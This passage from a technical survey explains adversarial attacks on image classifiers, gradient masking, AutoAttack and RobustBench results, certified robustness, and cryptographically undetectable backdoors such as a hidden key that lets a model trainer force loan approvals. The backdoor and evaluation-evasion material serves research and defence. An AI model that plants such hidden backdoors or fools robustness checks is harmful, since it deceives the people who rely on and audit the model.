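Many other defences lost nearly all of their apparent robustness. An early example is defensive distillation, from 2015, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first one instead of on the labels. Both networks divide their scores by a large number, called the temperature, before the softmax during training, and the temperature is set back to 1 afterwards. Distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded 100% of the time on networks trained with or without distillation.

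The softmax explains most of this. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns scores roughly 100 times as large as usual, so at a temperature of 1, a lead of 2 becomes a lead of 200. The softmax then gives the runner-up a probability of about e^−200, or 10^−87, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which is highest, so the decision boundary doesn't move. Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by computing gradients from the scores instead of the probabilities.

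An attack can fail because the classifier gives it useless gradients, even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

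Masking often comes from a processing step that has no useful derivative. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the real defence forwards but used a smooth substitute to compute the gradient, a technique known as BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Since a compressed picture looks much like the original, the substitute can pass the numbers through unchanged. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws.

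These techniques still work on new defences. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple image clean-up methods for AI agents that read pictures of web-shop pages. Against an attack that ignored the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Attacks that took the defence into account cut accuracy to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They note that breaking a single defence typically no longer counts as a research contribution. Individual attack papers broke ten defences in 2017, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022.

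### When a stronger attacker does worse

A white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one must have missed adversarial examples that exist. Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of gradient masking. They recommend comparing the attacks image by image as well as on average, since there should be very few images on which a gradient attack fails and a gradient-free one succeeds.

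Several other checks use the same logic. A many-step attack should beat a single-step one. If doubling the number of steps makes a difference, the search had not finished. As the budget grows, accuracy should eventually fall to the level of guessing. Mądry and colleagues mention a 2015 paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. At that budget the attacker can make every picture the same flat grey, so with ten equally common classes no classifier can be right more than a tenth of the time.

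These checks can expose a bad attack, but passing them doesn't show that an attack is good. Carlini and colleagues say their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass all of it. The gradient-free attacks used as a cross-check also do poorly against classifiers that behave randomly.

Carlini and colleagues mainly recommend adaptive evaluation, in which the evaluator designs an attack for the particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. The evaluator asks why existing attacks might fail on this classifier, then changes the loss, replaces a step that has no useful derivative, or averages over the randomness. They consider tests with unmodified attacks to be of "very limited utility" because people developed those attacks on older defences. Getting the defence to run is one practical obstacle. In the 2018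 study of nine defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating their security.

*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether language-model agents can do this work. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if perturbing the images cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 rewritten as student exercises. In March 2025, one agent broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the research code. Another, using a newer model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research code. In the final version of the paper, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report 87% and 37% for an ensemble of agents. The models are now well over a year old, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what agents can do.

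The agents' failures are weak evidence about the defences. The agent that broke 21% of the research code got only 31 of the 51 implementations to run in a usable form and could compute gradients for only 22. No agent broke any of the 16 that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

### A standard set of attacks

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and some evaluators may do it better than others. AutoAttack, from 2020, gives everyone the same set of four attacks, with settings that the user doesn't have to choose. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack and names the four attacks.

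| Attack | How it searches |
| --- | --- |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss | PGD that adjusts its own step size |
| Targeted Auto-PGD with a ratio of score differences as the loss | The same, aimed at particular wrong labels |
| Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a wrong label |
| Square Attack | Random changes to square patches, using scores but no gradients |

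The second attack uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by 100. This avoids the problem that defeated early attacks on distillation. Square Attack checks for gradient masking. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that a large study found lower accuracies with AutoAttack than the original publications had reported for almost all of the defences tested.

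AutoAttack is a fixed test, so defenders can design for it, deliberately or not. RobustBench therefore welcomes adaptive attacks and lists both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained. Three CIFAR-10 entries show how much the two can differ. MeanSparse adds a step to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Another defence inserts a layer based on differential equations, and k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer.

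| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Differential-equation layer | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples transferred from the underlying network |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

The network underneath MeanSparse scores 73.71%. Under AutoAttack, the extra step appeared to raise that score by more than one and a half points and set a new record, but under the adapted attack it lowered the score slightly. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. RobustBench lists the underlying network at 42.66% and MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack.

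The RobustBench leaderboard also excludes defences that behave randomly or run their own optimisation for each input, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

### The record in late 2026

The best empirical result on CIFAR-10 is still from 2024, when a network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists that network as first on RobustBench. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the state of the art, adding that it is not certified. On CIFAR-100, the best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

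Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The best known accuracy on RobustBench rose from 44.04% for the 2017 defence of Mądry and colleagues to 65.87% for a paper from October 2020, but had reached only 71.07% by 2023. The current record took 300 million synthetic training images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many smaller training runs and estimated that existing methods would need roughly 10^30 operations to match human performance, which is about 90%. They concluded that matching it will require better algorithms and architectures.

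Taking the dataset's labels as correct, the record network misclassifies 6.32% of the test images without any attack, and the attacks found perturbations that make it misclassify another 19.97%. Its error rate under attack is therefore at least 26.29%. For each of the remaining 73.71% of images, we know only that four attacks failed.

There are reasons to think a much better attack won't appear soon. Adversarially trained networks have held up under new attacks far better than defences that masked their gradients. Bartoldson and colleagues note that 40 rounds of PGD usually give an accuracy only about one point higher than AutoAttack. For several leading entries on RobustBench, an additional attack lowered the measured accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. These results are fairly good evidence of what current attacks can achieve, but weaker evidence of the true robust accuracy, because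 most of these attacks follow gradients and could be missing the same examples.

Comparing two networks by these figures also assumes that the attacks miss adversarial examples about equally often on both. RobustBench lists a smaller network by Bartoldson and colleagues at 71.59%, but this figure and the larger network's are both upper bounds, so the smaller network could still have the higher robust accuracy. The assumption is plausible for two networks trained in the same way. It was false for MeanSparse and the network it was built on, which AutoAttack ranked in the wrong order.

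## Why a certificate does not depend on how attacks are found

A better attack can lower a classifier's measured accuracy at any time. A certificate removes that risk for a given input, because it proves that the prediction is the same throughout the norm ball. The argument has three steps:

1. The rules require the attacker to submit some input x′ inside the ball around x.
2. The classifier provably gives every input in the ball the same label as x.
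3. The attacker's input therefore gets that label, whichever input it is.

This holds even for attacks that haven't been invented yet, since every attack ends with some x′ and step 2 covers them all. In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked whether such proofs could end the arms race between defences and attacks. For networks with one hidden layer, their method computes an error rate that no permitted attack, present or future, can exceed. On MNIST, this limit was 35% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, though the network's true error rate may be much lower.

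Step 1 is a rule the attacker is assumed to follow, so the argument does not apply to an attacker who can break it. Step 2 is a mathematical premise that somebody has to prove for each input, and a bug in the proving software could cause it to accept a false one.

### From "none found" to "none exists"

Nobody can check 10^3,780 images one at a time, so a proof has to cover them all together. The research group Locus Lab explains how in a blog post about its own certified defence. The correct class's lead over another class is the difference between their raw scores. If this lead is positive at the point in the ball where it is smallest, the label cannot change to that other class anywhere in the ball. The proof must show this for every other class.

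An attack computes the lead at particular points, so the lowest value it finds is at or above the true minimum. A proof needs a number at or below the minimum. If that number is positive, the minimum is positive too, even if nobody knows which input attains it. The number may be so far below the minimum that the proof fails and the question stays open, but an error in that direction never makes an unsafe input look safe.

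### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units that computes the score

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.3

and answers "yes" if s is above zero. At the input (0.5, 0.5) the score is 1 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.7. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, so each input may move up or down by as much as ε.

The simplest way to get a lower bound on the score is interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of values that each quantity in the network can take. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. For a layer that multiplies by weights W and adds an offset b, the rules are

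new μ = Wμ + b,

new r = |W|r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying the ReLU to both ends of a range gives the ends of the new range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

For the small network and any ε up to 0.5, the ranges are as follows.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
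| x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 − ε | 0.5 + ε |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 − 2ε | 1 + 2ε |
| x₁ − x₂ | −2ε | 2ε |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1 − 2ε | 1 + 2ε |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 2ε |
| s | 0.7 − 6ε | 0.7 + 2ε |

s is lowest when the first ReLU is at its lowest value and the second is at its highest, which gives (1 − 2ε) − 2(2ε) − 0.3 = 0.7 − 6ε. This is positive for any ε below 0.7/6, or about 0.117, so the answer is certified as "yes" up to that budget.

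The true radius is larger. Let the changes to x₁ and x₂ be a and b. If a is at least b, the second ReLU is on and the score is 0.7 − a + 3b, which is lowest at a = ε and b = −ε, where it equals 0.7 − 4ε. If a is less than b, the second ReLU is off and the score is 0.7 + a + b, which never falls below 0.7 − 2ε. The minimum over both cases is therefore 0.7 − 4ε, which reaches zero at the robust radius, ε = 0.7/4 = 0.175.

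Interval arithmetic falls short of this because it treats the two hidden units as if they had separate inputs. x₁ + x₂ is lowest when x₁ is at its minimum, while x₁ − x₂ is highest when x₁ is at its maximum. No single input can meet both conditions, but the bound allows for that combination.

The one-step gradient attack starts at (0.5, 0.5), where the second ReLU's input is exactly zero. The ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, and software usually takes it to be 0. The gradient of s is then (1, 1), so the attack lowers both inputs by ε and the score falls to 0.7 − 2ε. The attack succeeds only if ε is above 0.35, which is twice the true radius.

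| Budget ε | Interval bound on s | True lowest s | s after the one-step attack | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | robust and certified |
| 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | robust but not certified |
| 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | not robust, but the attack fails |
| 0.40 | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.1 | not robust, and the attack succeeds |

At a budget of 0.2, the attack tries (0.3, 0.3), and the answer is still "yes". But (0.7, 0.3) is also within the budget, and its score is 1 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.1.

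More steps do not help PGD when it starts at (0.5, 0.5), because the two inputs stay equal as they fall to (0.3, 0.3). From a random starting point, it finds (0.7, 0.3) if x₁ starts above x₂, which happens half the time. If the software took the slope at zero to be 1, the one-step attack would reach (0.7, 0.3). Whether the network looks safe therefore depends on a random draw and a programming convention, neither of which affects the interval bound.

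The same thing happens in real networks. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, a small convolutional network still classified an MNIST image of an 8 correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search found a perturbation within that budget that made the network classify the image as a 2.

### Who moves first

Goodfellow describes research on adversarial examples as a game in which the order of moves matters greatly. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacker's inputs and usually wins. His example is text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to block programs. Their designers, who play the attacker, have to choose a kind of distortion first, and neural networks have been able to read the results since 2013. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished classifier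 and adapt to it. Goodfellow calls this version extremely difficult and the main reason the problem is unsolved. White-box attacks belong to this second version because they use the weights of a classifier that has already been trained.

In logical terms, the two games differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". If the defender moves second, for every attack there only has to be some classifier that withstands it, whereas a defender who moves first needs one classifier that withstands every attack. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, build this difference into their definitions. Their "transferable attack" has to fool every defender without access to any model, while their "adversarial defence" requires the defender to publish a model before the attacker chooses any inputs. They point out that the absence of such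 an attack does not imply that such a defence exists.

A certificate is a claim that a fixed classifier gives the same label to every x′ in the ball around a fixed input x. An attacker who adapts to the defence is still choosing one of those x′, so the defender can safely publish the weights, the certificate and the proof, although an attacker may find it useful to learn which images have no certificate. If the defender later changes the classifier, even by rounding its weights to fit a smaller chip, the result is a different function and the old certificates no longer apply.

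### Why certified accuracy is the lowest of the three

The same reasoning puts the three measures of robust accuracy in order. Take one classifier, one set of test images, one norm and one budget. If the classifier labels an image correctly and has a certificate for it, the label is correct throughout the ball, so the image counts towards robust accuracy. If the label is correct throughout the ball, every permitted attack fails, so the image counts towards empirical robust accuracy as well. Therefore

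certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses this ordering to bound the true figure from above and below, since it is generally too hard to compute. For the small network, the corresponding distances are 0.117 for the certificate, 0.175 for the true radius and 0.35 for the attack.

Locus Lab gives an example of the gap between certified robust accuracy and robust accuracy. It trained a network to separate 12 points in a plane into two classes and drew a square of permitted changes around each point. The network classified all 12 correctly, and a method based on linear programming certified 8 of them. Three of the other four could not be certified because their squares crossed the decision boundary. The fourth point's square lay entirely on the correct side, but the bound was too loose to prove it. Certified robust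 accuracy was therefore 8 out of 12, and robust accuracy was 9 out of 12. Any attack that stays inside the squares would leave at least 9 points correctly classified.

A network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under attack for the same images and budget, provided that the verifier is sound and the attack respects the budget. Comparing the two accuracies is therefore a useful check on software, because if an attack brings accuracy below the certified level, the verifier, the attack code or both must have a bug. An attack that measured its budget from the wrong image, like the one Fort criticised, could produce such a result.

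### What "attack-agnostic" covers

People often call certificates attack-agnostic, which can sound like protection against everything. The table shows the small network's certificate for a budget of 0.1 with one thing changed at a time.

| Change | Does the certificate still apply? |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker uses a new search algorithm | yes |
| The attacker obtains the weights and the training data | yes |
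| The attacker has unlimited computing power | yes |
| There is no attacker, but a faulty sensor shifts both inputs by 0.1 | yes |
| The attacker may change each input by 0.2 | no |
| The attacker may change only one input, but by any amount | no: (0.5, 0.25) has a score of −0.05 |

The certificate therefore holds regardless of the attacker's algorithm, knowledge, computing power or intent, but only for the stated norm and budget. Brau and colleagues use the word "attack" because it is short, and they state explicitly that their mathematics does not require anyone to mean harm.

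Training a network on examples from a particular attack, such as PGD, may well affect how many inputs are robust and how easy that is to prove. But a certificate is a proof about the finished weights, so its validity doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

Gowal and colleagues applied this when they compared ordinary networks, networks trained on PGD examples and networks trained to improve a provable bound. They verified all of them with one exact solver, because a network trained with one kind of bound is often easy to verify only with that kind. If the solver did not finish an image within ten minutes, they used a faster, less exact method. If that failed too, they counted the image as attackable, so a timeout could only make a network look less robust than it was.

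A network trained on an attack may overfit to it, as Bastani and colleagues found, but training to improve a sound bound can't mislead in this way, because the bound is valid for any weights. If training raises the bound above zero, the input is robust.

A classifier can also be robust without anyone being able to prove it. Another can be easy to certify but not robust, such as Brau and colleagues' example of a linear classifier whose decision boundary runs close to the data. One can calculate its robust radius exactly, but the radius is tiny.

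### An estimate is not a bound

Weng and colleagues used "attack-agnostic" in a weaker sense, to describe CLEVER, a robustness score that one can compute without running an attack. CLEVER starts from a guarantee. Let g be the predicted class's margin over another class, and let L be the largest dual norm of the gradient of g in a ball around x. No perturbation that stays inside the ball and is smaller than g(x)/L can reduce this margin to zero.

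For the small network this gives the exact answer. The gradient of the score is (−1, 3) where x₁ is greater than x₂, and (1, 1) where it is smaller. The dual norm here, ℓ1, is 4 for the first gradient and 2 for the second, so L is 4 and the guaranteed distance is 0.7/4 = 0.175.

For a large network nobody knows L, so Weng and colleagues estimate it. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball and keep the largest gradient norm in each batch. They then fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for maximum values, to these 500 numbers and take its upper end point as the estimate of L. Dividing the lead by this estimate gives the CLEVER score. The method was fast enough for ImageNet networks, which exact verifiers could not handle.

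Random sampling can miss a small region with a steep gradient, just as PGD can miss an adversarial example. The estimate of L is then too low and the score too high, so the network looks safer than it is. In the original experiments on Inception-v3, with the least likely class as the target, the CLEVER score for 25% of the images exceeded the ℓ2 length of an adversarial perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack had found. A true lower bound cannot exceed the length of any adversarial perturbation. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small, and for two other ImageNet networks no more than 4% of images were affected.

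Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. His counterexample rounds every input up to the next multiple of 1/255 before passing it to the network. This hardly changes what the network does. With this step added to the small network, (0.7, 0.3) still flips the answer. But the output is now a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are all zero. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

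The theorem behind CLEVER requires a function with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase with vertical steps lacks. Goodfellow meets this requirement by replacing each vertical step with a very steep ramp. The ramps can be made narrow enough that the chance of sampling one is as small as desired. CLEVER runs no attack, but gradient masking can still mislead it because, as Goodfellow points out, it only estimates a bound.

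*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method uses raw scores, which avoids the vanishing gradients that saturated output units cause, and that sampling many random points makes it likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. The paper also discusses how to handle networks with a rounding step. These are reasonable defences of CLEVER as an estimate, but they don't make it a guarantee. A user who sees a high score still can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

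### Adversarial examples that nobody can find

One objection to certificates is that they require more than is necessary for security. A single adversarial example in a norm ball means the classifier is not robust there and cannot be certified, even if any computer would need billions of years to find the example and no attacker will ever benefit from it. Goodfellow suggests that, of two classifiers with equally many mistakes, security researchers should prefer the one whose mistakes are harder to find.

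Cryptography depends on this idea. Trying every key can break any cipher that protects long messages with a short key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, too many to try in practice. Cryptographers therefore aim for security against attackers with realistic computing power. They usually model these attackers as algorithms whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length.

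Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that a classifier can have this kind of security. They start with any classifier that has adversarial examples and attach a digital signature to each input. The signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. The new classifier refuses to answer if the signature is invalid.

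An attacker who changes the input needs a valid signature for the changed version, and forging one is infeasible. Each input also carries its own public key, encoded with an error-correcting code, so an attacker can't replace the key without exceeding the perturbation budget. Adversarial examples still exist, because each changed input has a valid signature that an attacker with unlimited computing power could find by trying every short string. The classifier therefore can't be certified, even though it is safe in practice.

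The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on them, but the very short signatures in this construction require an especially strong kind. The proof also measures perturbations by the number of changed symbols and allows the classifier to refuse to answer. Garg and colleagues have a second construction that always answers, but it works only for a specially designed task.

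The hardness in both constructions comes from added signatures, which ordinary photographs don't have. Garg and colleagues say it is an open question whether image classification can benefit in this way. They also prove a converse. If efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, and one can efficiently generate examples of its task, then one can also generate logical puzzles that have solutions no efficient algorithm can find. A defender who relies on adversarial examples being hard to find therefore relies on a hard computational problem, whether or not anyone has identified it.

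Limits on computing power can also work against the defender. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, describe a task in which the first bit of each input identifies its class. In one class the remaining bits are random, and in the other they come from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits without a secret. An ordinary classifier only needs to read the first bit. But an attacker can set that bit to 0 in every input, which takes almost no computing power. The classifier then has to distinguish random from pseudorandom bits, which would require breaking the generator.

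This task comes from earlier work by Bubeck and colleagues. Degwekar and colleagues construct stronger versions. In one, an efficient classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. This version assumes only that one-way functions exist. In another, robust classifiers exist but none is efficient. That result requires only functions that are hard to compute on typical inputs, not cryptography.

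They also prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task yields one-way functions. They would be very surprised if natural image classification yielded cryptography, so they suggest that robust image classifiers may be learnable and that researchers just haven't found the right algorithm. The same intuition counts against the hope that ordinary networks' adversarial examples happen to be hard to find, since Garg and colleagues' converse implies that this would also make image classification a source of hard problems.

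More recent work weakens that intuition. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that some fairly natural networks contain cryptographic hardness. These networks begin with a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and their later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences very much. Such a network has pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, but no efficient algorithm can find them, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. These pairs are the opposite of adversarial examples in the narrow sense, which are almost identical inputs with different outputs.

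A cryptographer can prove that anyone who forged a signature could also solve a problem that experts have studied for decades. No comparable proof exists for the networks that people actually use to classify images, including those whose defence relies on surviving AutoAttack. The evidence that their remaining adversarial examples are hard to find is that current attacks don't find them. Brau and colleagues note that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that some networks and inputs are probably hard for every algorithm, but a particular trained network may not be among them.

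A computational guarantee would need to specify a limit on the attacker's computing resources as well as the norm and ε. Gluch and colleagues prove that every classification task that is learnable with modest resources has either an attack that fools every defender with at most about the square root of the attacker's resources, or a defence that withstands every attacker with at most about the square root of the defender's. In their result, the defence may also flag suspicious inputs, and the attacker is not confined to a norm ball. A defender relying on such a guarantee would always need far more computing power than any attacker, whereas a certificate holds however much computing power the attacker has.

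### Adversarial examples that only one person can find

Whether an adversarial example can be found also depends on who is looking for it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a backdoor. With the backdoor's key, the company can change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

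Their first construction works on any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It treats part of each input as a signature on the rest and changes the classifier's answer whenever the signature is valid. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

Suppose the original classifier was perfectly robust. The altered one has an adversarial example close to every input, so its robust accuracy is zero, but every efficient attack by an outsider fails. The bank's tests would therefore give an empirical robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy, even though the holder of the key could fool the classifier on any input. A sound verifier would not certify any input, provided the norm ball is large enough to include the backdoor's changes.

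Anyone who reads the code of that classifier might notice the signature check. Two further constructions, both for networks with a single hidden layer, hide the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. In both, the company trains the network as instructed and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. One relies on the assumption that lattice problems are hard in the worst case, and the other on the assumption that it is hard to detect a faint pattern hidden in random high-dimensional data (sparse PCA).

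Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. It limits which certificates one can compute, but doesn't make any certificate false. Suppose an honest training method always produces robust networks, and an efficient, sound verifier certifies them. The verifier could never certify a backdoored copy, because every input to that copy has an adversarial example nearby. Anyone could then use the verifier to tell honest networks from backdoored ones, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor. So if a training method allows an undetectable backdoor, no efficient verifier can reliably certify the honest networks, even though they are robust.

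It is uncertain how far this applies to real networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which an already trained network doesn't have. Bogdanov and colleagues add that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. That backdoor therefore gives the company no real advantage, even if it is undetectable.

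*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the guarantee of undetectability to modern image classifiers. In one CIFAR-10 test, a backdoored network classified 93% of altered ship pictures as trucks, compared with 33% for a clean network. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%.

The attacker also needs more control over training than many backdoor attacks assume. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that nobody can plant a backdoor with this kind of secrecy just by supplying mislabelled training examples. If training can learn the secret rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. The attacker has to tamper with something else, such as the weights or the random numbers. An organisation that trains its own classifier and generates its own random numbers is therefore much less exposed than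 the bank.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe how the bank can protect itself without finding the backdoor. It can add random noise to each input several times and average the classifier's answers. The averaged classifier changes only gradually as the input changes, so small perturbations have little effect on it. This guarantee holds however maliciously somebody designed the original classifier, so nobody has to inspect the original's weights. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and a company that knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that uses larger changes to the input.

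## How certificates are computed and how much they cover

The four main ways to obtain a certificate are to average a classifier's answers over random noise, to find the worst permitted input exactly, to bound the worst case with a simplified version of the network, and to build a network whose scores can only change slowly as the input changes. These methods require different information about the classifier, and they differ greatly in how much computation they take and how many robust images they fail to certify.

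### Finding the worst case exactly

In many networks the ReLUs are the only nonlinear parts, and each ReLU is either off (it outputs zero) or on (it passes its input through unchanged). For any one combination of these states the whole network is a linear function, so linear programming can search the inputs in the ball that produce that combination and find the one where the correct class has its smallest lead. If the smallest lead over all combinations is positive, the image is robust. If it is negative, the input where it occurs is an adversarial example.

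The hand calculation for the network with two hidden units worked this way and had only two cases. Fifty ReLUs that could each be on or off would give up to 2^50 combinations, about 10^15, so practical verifiers have to avoid checking each one.

Two groups showed in 2017 how to give the problem to existing kinds of solver. Guy Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, so that it could handle ReLUs. Their program, Reluplex, at first lets a ReLU's input and output disagree, then repairs the disagreements, and splits into cases only when the repairs keep failing. Vincent Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, which allows linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a ReLU's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

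y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), where z is 0 or 1.

With z = 0 these constraints force y to be 0, and with z = 1 they force y to equal x. A ReLU whose input can't change sign inside the ball needs no z, so tight bounds l and u save a lot of computation.

Katz and colleagues also proved that exact verification is NP-complete, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let the inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds, and the sum of such units is zero only if every clause holds. Fractional inputs could make the sum zero without solving the puzzle, but the network can detect them because ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. A verifier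 that could always determine quickly whether the network can reach a given output would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include a benchmark of 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each.

### Bounding the worst case with a larger set

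A relaxation replaces the outputs that a network can reach with a larger set that is easier to search. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published the best-known version in 2017, and it is the defence that Locus Lab's blog post explains. They drop the whole-number variable z and let each undecided ReLU take any output in a triangle:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The true output always lies on one of the two lower sides. Every constraint is now linear, so one linear program can find the smallest lead over the enlarged set without splitting into cases. Solving that program is still slow for a large network. Wong and Kolter therefore use the dual problem, in which every feasible solution gives a valid lower bound. They can find a good bound with about as much computation as a backward pass. This is fast enough to repeat throughout training, so training can adjust the weights to make the bound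 tight.

For the network with two hidden units, interval arithmetic certified budgets of up to 0.117. The triangle relaxation keeps track of how a ReLU's output depends on the inputs. It gives a bound of 0.7 − 4ε, which is the true minimum, so it certifies the full robust radius of 0.175.

The bound isn't always so good. Take a network with a single input x that may vary between −1 and 1, and the score

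s = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5).

The true score never falls below 0.1. But at x = 0.5 the triangle allows the first ReLU to output 0.75, when its real output is 0.5, so the lower bound is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. The method can't certify this input, although it is robust.

This error is conservative because the enlarged set contains every output the network can produce, so the extra points can only lower the bound.

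Raghunathan and colleagues relax a different problem, for networks with one hidden layer. The lead can fall by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient. That gradient depends on which hidden units are on, so finding the largest norm means maximising jointly over all on/off patterns and all patterns of signs for the pixel changes. One can write both patterns as a single list v of entries that are 1 or −1, and the quantity to maximise depends only on the products vᵢvⱼ. These products form a matrix with ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming maximises over all matrices with those two properties, including many that no list v could produce. The maximum it finds may be too large but never too small, so the certificate is again valid.

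On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Wong and Kolter proved an upper limit of 5.8% on the worst-case error of a convolutional network, compared with Raghunathan and colleagues' limit of 35%. The networks differ as well as the relaxations, so the improvement isn't all due to the relaxation. Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact verifier on a network trained by Wong and Kolter's method and found that the true worst-case error was 4.38%, so about 1.4% of the test images were robust but had no certificate. The gap is this small only because the training minimised that same bound. On an ordinary network, the same relaxation certifies almost nothing at this budget.

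### What exact verifiers can handle

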